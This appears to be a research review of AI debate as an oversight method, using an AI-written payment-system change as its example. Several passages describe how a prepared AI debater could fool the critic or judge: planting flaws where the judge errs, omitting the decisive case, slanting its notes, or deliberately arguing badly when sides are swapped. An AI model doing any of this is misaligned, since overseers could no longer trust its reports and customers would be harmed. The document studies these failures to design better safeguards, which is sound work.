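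Suppose the claim is that most of the 99 published studies on a question support a certain statistical assumption, and Alice says that 66 of them do. She would have to be wrong about at least 17 of those 66 to leave a minority of 49. If Bob thinks she has a 5% chance of being wrong about each one, he expects 3.3 errors. The chance of 17 or more is then at most 3.3/17, or about 19%, even if the errors tend to occur together. Bob's doubt about the conclusion is therefore at most 66/17 times his doubt about a single study. This ratio is just under 4, and it approaches 4 as the number of studies grows if Alice still counts two-thirds of them as support, so ρ = 4.

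If Alice had counted only 50 supporting studies, a single error would overturn the majority and ρ would be 50. A 2% doubt about each study could then make the conclusion certainly false, because it is possible that exactly one of the 50 is wrong, with each equally likely to be that one. The obfuscated argument with ten subclaims follows the same pattern, with a ρ of 10.

When every step is stable enough and Alice knows the correct answer to every subclaim, she can win against any estimator. This half of the theorem is called completeness. For example, if ρ is 4 and Alice splits the claim three times, the reward at the start is worth 1/256, and the stakes then rise to 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1, when the judge decides.

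Suppose Alice's claim is true and Bob says it is certainly false. He saves the 1/256 that he would have paid her for agreeing. If he then estimates the subclaims truthfully, they imply that the claim is true, and Alice gains the full 1/64. He can avoid that loss by being wrong about the subclaims too, but with ρ = 4 he has to be off by at least 25 percentage points on one of them. Alice picks that one, and the stake rises fourfold to 1/16, so an error of 25 points again loses him 1/64. However Bob spreads the error over the rounds, he loses at least 1/64 on average, four times what he saved.

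The 2025 version required errors to shrink from the subclaims up to the claim. The corrected version lets them grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but this makes training harder. The difference in reward between an honest and a lying Alice shrinks roughly as 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels, so a developer would need to run about ρ^d debates to see a useful signal. With older recursive protocols, where the critic might have to pick subclaims at random, the number would be q^d.

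Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument can be made stable if each claim has enough independent evidence behind it. This stability is lost if the pieces of evidence share an error, for instance if several tests rely on the same faulty simulation of the payment server. The protocol does not check whether evidence is independent, so somebody has to establish that by other means. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post by someone who does not work on debate, discusses this gap. A prepared author could exploit the gap by presenting many tests that look separate but share one hidden assumption.

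### What the estimator needs to know

The result changes if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example with ten subclaims, she could pick one of the nine true ones, call Bob's 90% too low and gain 0.1w every time, or pick the false one, call his estimate too high and gain 0.9w. Either way, she gains by knowing more than Bob, even though her original answer was wrong.

A reader raised this case under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Irving replied that the theory assumes debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that any result of this kind needs a "B knows what A knows" condition. If Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context and the two models are similar, she should not be able to hide anything from him. If she is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects there to be arguments that she can navigate but Bob cannot defend against. In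 the payment example, the critic has not seen the author's context, so only half of Irving's condition holds.

The formal guarantee against a lying Alice, called soundness, shows in more detail what Bob needs. For every strategy Alice might use, there is an estimator that limits her average reward to at most

P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an Alice who always answers correctly earns at least 1/256, and one who always answers wrongly earns at most η. This half of the theorem does not require a stable argument. An unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose, but it does not help a dishonest one.

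The theorem describes Bob as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates, of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²)

where n is the length of the question in bits. Any gate may run Alice's strategy and use the result. The factor 2^(3q) appears because q subclaims can be true or false in 2^q combinations, and Bob has to keep track of a probability for each of them. Every extra subclaim multiplies the bound by more than eight.

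With five subclaims per level, three levels, ρ = 4 and η = 1/2,560 (a tenth of what an honest Alice earns), the formula gives about ten trillion times n, before a constant that the notation leaves out. This is an upper limit on what Bob needs, and a much smaller circuit may be enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's because q stays fixed as questions get longer. In the payment example, though, the critic has a hundredth of the author's compute, and the theorem provides no guarantee for an estimator with less compute than the prover.

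Bob must also be able to run Alice. The author's strategy includes its notes, its test results and everything else it learned in fifty hours, so a fresh copy of the model cannot simulate the author the way it can simulate another fresh copy. A single query might take little compute if the fresh copy had the notes, but without them it would have to repeat the work.

Finally, the proof constructs Bob only after Alice has settled on a strategy. The result therefore concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (Alice) commits to a strategy that earns it the most possible against a follower (Bob) who then gives the best response. In the Go experiments, the advantage went to whichever side had most recently prepared against a fixed opponent. The soundness theorem gives that position to Bob, but an author that has spent hours studying a fixed critic holds it instead.

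The construction starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. It looks for a way Alice's strategy could distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth, adjusts the estimates to remove that difference, and repeats until no remaining difference is large enough to matter. Each adjustment requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure. The construction proves that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training has to find one another way. They recommend several updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to a best response.

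The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It gives Alice a reason to learn to answer correctly, but the judge cannot reliably tell from the score of one debate whether Alice's answer in that debate is right.

### How much this changes

Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Judges could already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was distinguishing long honest arguments from dishonest ones, and Barnes wrote that the new protocol does not solve the original examples. Under the 2025 definition of stability, the protocol excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be correct.

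Barnes sees two ways the problem could still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, or most things that debaters know may have a compact and stable argument behind them. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Second, somebody might design a protocol that recognizes when debaters could easily locate any flaw in an argument. For example, people who understand number theory can judge a proposed lemma quickly, even when a full written proof would be long. Such a protocol could accept some large, delicate arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

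Irving agreed with this assessment and said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. He hoped for new datasets designed to probe for obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted future experiments to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, since a small improvement over a baseline is little evidence of this.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people had a consistent bias, such as rating every negatively worded claim as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so she could lead Bob to a claim that the judge will get wrong. Bob would then have to either predict the judge's biased answer, making his own estimates inconsistent, or contradict the judge. Irving agreed that such biases are a big issue and can make the whole approach unsafe. A debater that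 has prepared against the judge therefore keeps its advantage under this protocol.

### A test with trained language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, which are about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover argued about whether a proposed answer was correct. Both players began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Two larger commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

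After each training round, the estimator learned from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the correct value of 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning and updated once for every five estimator updates, consistent with the theory that the follower, here the estimator, should adapt faster.

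Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost identically to the untrained model, so the rewards had hardly influenced it. Guan and Hou repeated the training with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and got similar results, with rewards near zero. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

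A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's first subclaim did not properly represent the claim it was meant to support, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though it was given the passage. When subclaims have no clear connection to the claim above them, the judge's verdict on the last one provides little information about the original answer, and the rewards are mostly noise.

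Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have the right equilibrium even though ordinary training cannot reach it, and they call this failure structural instead of a matter of scale. Their results show that the gap between equilibrium and training is a real concern, but they are weaker evidence that the failure is structural, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, the judges were noisy, and the training did not directly reward sensible subclaims. Guan and Hou say that the results do not refute the protocol. They also included no arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment does not show how the protocol would handle obfuscation. If anything, the set-up favoured the estimator, which learned from subclaim labels that a human overseer could not supply for hard questions.

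### Checking a subclaim at prescribed odds

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol in 2026 for the same class of problems. Bob no longer estimates how likely each subclaim is. At every level:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her answers do not imply the claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ from her answers and the rule that connects them to the claim. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the argument is too sensitive to small errors and Alice loses.
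3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with odds that the calculation gives him, and the debate moves on to it.

At the last level, the judge checks the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the claim, and Bob picks one of the 66 at random to check. If most of the 99 do not support the claim, at least 17 of her 66 answers must be false, so he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. If she counts only 50 supporting studies, he would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching an error, and under a limit of 4 she loses without any check.

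Some arguments call for checking some items with higher probability than others. Suppose the conclusion also depends on a database being accurate. One error there is enough to overturn the conclusion, whereas it takes 17 errors among the 66 studies. Bob gives the database a weight of 1 and each study a weight of 1/17, so any set of errors that overturns the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. All the weights add up to about 4.9, and he picks an item to check with probability proportional to its weight. He therefore checks the database about a fifth of the time, and if there are enough errors to overturn the conclusion, he has at least a 20% chance of picking a false answer, wherever the errors are.

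The smallest total weight that works is called fractional block sensitivity, a measure from an older branch of complexity theory. Li and colleagues show that it equals ρ. Bob can calculate it from the structure of the argument without knowing where the flaw is or whether any subclaim is true. This suits an unprepared critic far better than simulating the author.

If Bob is on a false claim, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of still being on one after the next choice. Over d levels, he catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and 99 subclaims at each level, the figures are:

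| Levels | Chance of catching a false answer in one run | Runs for a 95% chance | Claims at the bottom of the full argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1/4 | 11 | 99 |
| 3 | at least 1/64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | at least 1/1,024 | 3,067 | about 9.5 billion |

The judge does a larger share of the work than under doubly-efficient debate, which reduces a dispute to a single step. An engineer who spent one minute on each of 191 claims would need more than three hours.

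### What preparation can still achieve

Honest play is a dominant strategy for both players in this game, meaning it is each player's best choice whatever the other does. Alice always wins if she is honest and has a stable argument, and an honest Bob has at least the stated chance of catching any false answer, however Alice plays. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, because the best estimator can depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways. The new guarantee also holds for every question, not only on average. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable and tractable when the goal is a dominant strategy, but their work is theoretical and they did not train any models.

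This guarantee limits one of the main advantages of preparation. An author could study Bob for a year, learn his odds exactly and place its false answers where he is least likely to look, but it would still have at least a 1/64 chance of losing each run in the three-level example. Practising on a copy of Bob would not lower that risk, because one random draw does not predict the next. In the earlier payment-code example, an author with 20 flawed versions could search for one that a predictable critic always missed. If the critic checks at random and makes 191 fresh runs, each version has at most a 5% chance of passing.

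But the theorem assumes that the judge decides the final claim correctly. An author that knows which claims the judge tends to get wrong can put its false answers in those claims. Repeating the debate does not correct an error that the judge makes every time.

The judge also has to recognize whether the subclaims establish the claim. "Most of the tests passed" is a stable argument with a low ρ, but it does not show that a payment system is safe if one untested case can send money to the wrong account. Li and colleagues assume people can easily verify this connection, and under their protocol the debater loses if it fails. An author with fifty hours to prepare could look for a split into subclaims that seems valid to the engineer but leaves out the case that matters.

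### The price of rejecting delicate arguments

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose a judge and an honest critic work together, can see the whole argument, and may ask for m human judgements in any order. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, some set of errors would overturn the conclusion but have at most an m/ρ^d chance of being found. To be right 95% of the time whether or not the conclusion is true, the judge and critic need at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgements. For ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, that is 58, compared with the protocol's 191.

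This lower bound treats human judgement as a black box, which the critic can learn about only by asking. It does not cover a critic that already knows something about the answers. A critic that has found the false claim needs only one check, so preparation still helps even though this protocol does not require it. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They think it unlikely that anyone could avoid treating human judgement as a black box, since that would mean reading its rules like code.

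Arguments that are true but delicate can also lose. Suppose the case for the payment system's safety has 10,000 steps and all of them must be right. Then ρ is 10,000, and under a limit of 4 the author loses even if every step is correct. Arranging the steps in four levels of ten does not help, because each level has a ρ of 10 and the chance of catching an error is still only one in 10⁴. The developer could raise the limit to 10 and accept the argument, but a 95% chance of catching one bad step would then take about 30,000 runs, which is more work than checking all 10,000 steps.

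Chen and colleagues, whose single-prover method faces the same obstacle, suggest making some tasks more robust through repetition, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works when the errors are random slips in judgement, but one bad line of code can still make a whole system unsafe.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to give machine-checked proofs, in a language such as Lean, for claims that depend on every step being correct, and using debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. The payment system's author could prove that the program never processes two approvals of the same transfer at once, and then debate whether the program's description of the bank's servers is accurate. Nobody yet knows how many important questions can be divided this way.

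## More time, compute and access for the less prepared side

A developer could leave the rules of debate as they are and give the payment system's critic more time, more information or a better position. How much that helps depends on the extent to which effort, rather than truth, determines who wins. Economists have studied the same question in lawsuits.

### Effort and truth in a lawsuit

Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed a formula in which the plaintiff's chance of winning depends on both sides' efforts and on the defendant's true fault. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, give it as

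p = F·x^α / (F·x^α + (1 − F)·y^α)

where x is the plaintiff's effort and y the defendant's. F, between 0 and 1, measures how far the defendant is at fault, and α measures how strongly effort affects the outcome. When both sides make the same effort, p equals F.

Suppose the payment code is flawed, the critic is the plaintiff, F is 0.8 and α is 1. The author and the critic are equally likely to win when 0.2y = 0.8x, which means the author puts in four times the critic's effort. In general, the side that is wrong has an even chance of winning when its effort is (F/(1 − F))^(1/α) times the other side's. With F still at 0.8, that multiple is 16 if α is 0.5 and 2 if α is 2. With α at 1, the critic wins 4% of the time if the author puts in a hundred times as much effort, and 80% of the time if their efforts are equal. To win 90% of the time, the critic would need 2.25 times the author's effort,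 or about 112 hours.

Hirshleifer and Osborne call an outcome just when the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault, and equal effort by both sides achieves this. That standard makes sense for dividing blame, but an engineer wants the side defending flawed code to lose every time, so equal resources would still leave too many errors.

Osório and Luppi object that in a formula like this, enough spending can make even a weak case almost certain to win. In their own version, part of each side's argument is weak and the opponent can turn it to its own use. With a and b as the solid shares of the plaintiff's and defendant's arguments, the simplest form is

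p = (a·x + (1 − b)·y) / (x + y)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the two sides are again even when the author spends four times the critic's effort, but the critic's chance never falls below 40%, however much effort the author spends. The table compares the two formulas with the earlier example of a 10,000-step argument containing one wrong step, where the critic checks 100 steps in half an hour. The author has spent fifty hours in every case.

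| Critic's hours | Chance of winning, first formula | Chance of winning, second formula | Chance of finding the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 40% | 1% |
| 5 | 29% | 45% | 10% |
| 12.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 80% | 65% | 100% |

The formulas are assumptions about how courts behave, and their results differ most for the hundredfold gap in the payment example. They fit litigation better than debate. *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2019) assumes that both litigants know the true merits and only the court does not, whereas the critic does not know at first whether the code is flawed. Each additional effort by a litigant also makes their case a little more persuasive, but a critic may search for hours without success before finding a failing test that settles the question.

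### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Computer scientists have designed disputes in which a liar gains almost nothing from having more resources. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum consider a client that has a weak computer and sends the same program to several untrusted servers. The client gets the correct result if at least one server is honest.

When two servers report different results, the client asks both for a short code that identifies the state of the computation at the halfway point. The servers first disagreed in the first half if the codes differ, and in the second half if they match. The client keeps halving the disputed range until it finds a single step that both servers start in the same state but finish in different states. It then runs that step itself and rejects the server that got it wrong. A dispute about a quadrillion steps takes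 about 50 rounds.

The honest server wins even against an opponent with a million times its computing power, but it must be able to carry out the whole computation itself, as in doubly-efficient debate.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach to judging machine-learning models from their outputs alone. The learner questions two competing provers, one of them honest, and can assess the models more accurately and with fewer resources than it could alone. The provers may exceed the learner in computing power, access to the true answers or knowledge of the models. Both provers are powerful, so the result covers a weak judge but not a weak critic.

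### What a richer attacker can do on a blockchain

The largest practical use of these disputes is on Ethereum, a blockchain, or public record that many computers maintain together. Ethereum is expensive to use, so cheaper networks called optimistic rollups process transactions and post only the results to it. Ethereum accepts a result after about a week unless somebody disputes it. If somebody does, the two sides narrow the dispute to one step, which Ethereum checks.

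An attacker cannot win such a dispute on the merits, but it can pose as thousands of participants and post thousands of false claims. The honest defender pays a fee for every move and must answer in time. If the defender runs out of money or computing power, a false claim can win. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) describes two ways the original refereed protocol could handle many participants. It could remove one liar per round, which can delay the result indefinitely, or hold every dispute at once, which can require unlimited resources from the honest side.

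Arbitrum, one of these rollups, first used chess clocks. Each side had about a week in total for its moves, because an attacker might block the other side's messages for that long. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker could abuse this allowance. The attacker posts a false claim under one identity and uses its other identities to back the true one. Those identities then challenge the false claim one after another and lose on purpose, as slowly as they can. With ten identities, the attacker could delay the result for roughly 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore allowed only approved participants.

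BoLD, which replaced that system in February 2025, makes participants commit to the entire history of the computation, so anyone can take over the defence of a true claim and nobody can defeat the claim by defending it badly on purpose. All disputes run at the same time, and each claim has a timer that runs while it has no rival. A dispute ends within two challenge periods, or about two weeks, however many false claims the attacker posts.

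Deposits, which only honest participants get back, limit the number of false claims. Arbitrum's documentation proposes a deposit of 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) for posting a result, with smaller deposits for the finer stages of a dispute. With these amounts, an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. A ratio of 1,000 to one would require a deposit of a million ether, worth about $2.6 billion when Arbitrum made the calculation, which almost no one could afford.

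Dave uses a tournament, so false claims mostly eliminate one another. In the recommended version, the honest claim faces at most three others at once. A claim that runs out of time loses the match but stays in the tournament until it has lost 21 matches. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a shorter account of the same work, explains that the limit is 21 because an attacker who could block messages for a week in total could make the honest claim time out at most 20 times. The organizers also match claims with similar records, because an attacker who chose the pairings could sacrifice half its claims to protect the rest and draw the dispute out for months.

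Nehab and colleagues compared what a defender would need against an attacker willing to lose three million ether:

| Protocol | Deposit (ether) | Other expenses (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| An earlier tournament by the same group | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, simplified to a single stage | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD with three stages | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

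Victor Shoup, one of BoLD's designers, agrees that Dave is much cheaper to defend. He calculates in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that the defender's cost grows with the square root of the attacker's budget in single-stage BoLD and with the logarithm of that budget in Dave. But Dave's low deposits also make it cheap for an attacker to delay withdrawals. Even in a faster variant of Dave, an attacker could hold up every withdrawal for an extra 1.75 days by risking 3 ether. Shoup estimates the harm at about 1.4 ether in a typical week and 200 ether if everyone were trying to withdraw at once.

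Shoup also found that once an attacker has posted about ten false claims, it is cheaper for the defender to produce a cryptographic proof of the whole result than to keep answering them, which caps the defender's total cost at less than 2 ether. Bitcoin's simpler programming language rules out some of these designs. In the Bitcoin protocol described in *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), the honest side starts with a few disputes and roughly doubles the number each round, paying for later disputes with its winnings from earlier ones, so its own deposit stays the same size.

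Extra time, compute and access help only if someone uses them to check claims. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that these protocols presuppose at least one honest participant who checks results and is ready to object. When false claims are rare, everyone is tempted to leave the checking to others. Similarly, a critic that almost always reviews sound code may learn to approve it without much work, because that is the easiest way to be right.

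All these disputes concern computations that a machine can check exactly. Everyone agrees on the starting point and on what each step should do, and the referee decides the last step without error. If an engineer judged each match and was wrong 5% of the time, an honest claim would survive 20 matches in a row only 36% of the time, and honest debaters would regularly lose their deposits. Such a protocol could settle a claim like "these tests produce this output" but not one like "this payment system is safe".

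### A larger budget for the critic

The most direct remedy is to give the critic more compute before and during the debate, so that it can redo more of the author's stored analysis. In the 10,000-step example, each extra hour adds two percentage points to the chance of finding the wrong step. Matching the author's fifty hours would make detection certain, but it would also double the compute spent on every change.

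The budget a critic needs depends on the flaw. OpenAI's code reviewer caught many serious bugs on a small budget. In the July 2026 best-of-n experiment, a larger budget for choosing persuasive critiques made no detectable difference overall.

Extra compute is a poor defence when the author has studied the critic's habits, as KataGo's losses to a trained attacker showed. Changing the critic, or adding a second one with different weaknesses, is likely to be a better use of the money. More compute may not help with a planted flaw either, if finding it would take years. Access to the author's notes may then help more than any feasible amount of extra time.

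### Adjournment when a new claim appears

Courts give the other side weeks to answer an expert's report. A debate could similarly pause whenever a debater introduced a claim that its opponent had not seen. The pause would offset the debater's advantage from surprise and prepared replies. It would also use compute more efficiently than giving the opponent more for the whole debate, because the opponent would already know which claim to examine.

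The closest evidence comes from the mathematics experiment described earlier, in which preparation stopped helping once both models could think at length about the question. But if the author's claim rests on twenty hours of testing, a half-hour pause is too short for the critic to repeat it. The critic would need 100 such pauses to match fifty hours of preparation. And if the author never mentions simultaneous approvals, the critic will get no pause to examine them.

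Adjournment also gives the author a way to cause delay. If every new claim led to a half-hour pause, 40 minor claims would add 20 hours. The blockchain protocols suggest two limits. Each side could have a single time allowance to divide among the claims as it liked, and a debater could lose points for each claim that turned out to be false or irrelevant. An allowance can still fail if the author makes enough claims to exhaust the critic's time, so the author's claims should extend the critic's allowance. A penalty for irrelevant claims works only if the judge can recognize them.

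The OpenAI researchers let human debaters return to an earlier round after an unexpected answer, a rule with a similar purpose. They did not measure how much the extra round helped.

### Access to the author's working notes

The author's notes could save the critic most of the fifty hours. They might list the designs that failed, the tests the author ran and the places where the old code behaved oddly. A model can usually read text much faster than it can write it, so the critic might read several hours' worth of notes in minutes. If the author planted a flaw, or found one and didn't report it, the notes may even show where it is. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate similarly requires an estimator that can query the prover's strategy.

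Written disclosure of the final argument, as in court, would leave out most of the preparation behind it. But if people expect an opponent to read their notes, they may write fewer of them or write them with that reader in mind. A model trained in debates with open notes would be under the same pressure. Automatic logs of the commands and tests it ran would be harder to slant than its own summary.

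Honest notes can also mislead a critic. If the author assumed from the start that two servers never approve the same transfer, its notes will be full of tests based on that assumption, and a critic that starts with them may adopt it too. Even a model's own advance notes seemed to distract it in the mathematics experiment. A developer could give the notes to one critic and withhold them from another, though this would require a second review.

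In the debate experiments described earlier, both debaters had the same source text or worked from the same problem. This ruled out private documents, but the experiments do not show what a critic would gain from reading its opponent's work.

### Swapping the sides

The developer could also use the author's preparation by having the author argue against its own code. The developer would run the debate twice. In the first debate, the author defends the code and the critic attacks it. In the second, the critic defends the code and the author is rewarded for convincing the judge that the code is unsafe, so an author that knows about the problem with simultaneous approvals gains by revealing it.

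The two results together are more informative than either alone. If "safe" wins both times, even the debater who had spent fifty hours with the code could not convince the judge that it was unsafe. If the author wins both times, preparation or skill may have decided the debates, and the judge should look at the author's objection. A test that fails when the engineer runs it settles the question, but an objection that the critic merely had no time to answer does not, because an author can also invent plausible faults in sound code.

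Swapping sides doubles the number of debates, as does the earlier suggestion to give each side the larger budget once. It helps against stored analysis of the code, and it can expose tricks that work on the judge whichever side uses them. It does not help with a flaw that neither debater can find. It also relies on the author wanting to win. A model that wanted the flaw to reach customers could deliberately argue badly in the second debate, and "safe" would then win both. A fresh copy of the model with the author's notes might be a more reliable attacker.

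None of the AI debate experiments described earlier had unequally prepared debaters swap sides, so there is no measurement of how often swapping would expose a flaw.

### A judge who may rule a claim unproven

The remaining option leaves the critic as it is and changes what happens when the critic fails. In the design Bowman (2023) describes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about research at New York University and Anthropic, the judge reports a confidence level and does not have to pick a winner. The judge can still stay at 50–50 when one debater has answered every point and argued much better but has not given fully satisfactory evidence. Bowman would accept many unresolved debates as long as the resolved ones were right.

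An unprepared critic does less harm under this rule because the author has to prove its case to the judge even if the critic raises no objection. An audience member asked Bowman what would happen if both AI systems shared a mistaken theory, so that the critic had no counterargument. Bowman replied that the design crucially relies on the human to check everything, and that a successful case would often be close to a proof.

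Michael and colleagues tested a version of this with human debaters. Judges were right about 84% of the time, and Bowman reports that they were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions. An overseer who acted only on confident verdicts would therefore have avoided more than half of the errors. But both debaters had read the same story, so the figures do not measure how well judges withhold judgement when one side is much better prepared. Bowman also warned that the design fails if people have blind spots that training cannot remove. An author that has studied the judge could try to make the judge confidently wrong.

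The drawback is that good work may also go unproven. Guerra and colleagues show this in a model of standards of proof in civil lawsuits. For a plaintiff with a very strong case, raising the standard from "more likely than not" to "beyond a reasonable doubt" cuts the chance of winning from almost 100% to 25%. The exact figures depend on the formula they chose, but the same trade-off makes delicate true arguments lose under the protocol with a limit on ρ. Bowman acknowledges that the approach does not work when the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

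The developer must also decide what happens to code when the verdict is unproven. If unproven code goes live, the author only has to confuse the judge. If it is blocked, the critic can stop any change by creating enough doubt, without any preparation. Bowman's debaters earn rewards according to the judge's confidence, so at 50–50 neither gains. A critic that expects to lose would therefore benefit from confusing the judge, even when the code is sound. Blocking unproven code is still the safer choice for a payment system, since the bank can keep running the old version while the author prepares a simpler case.
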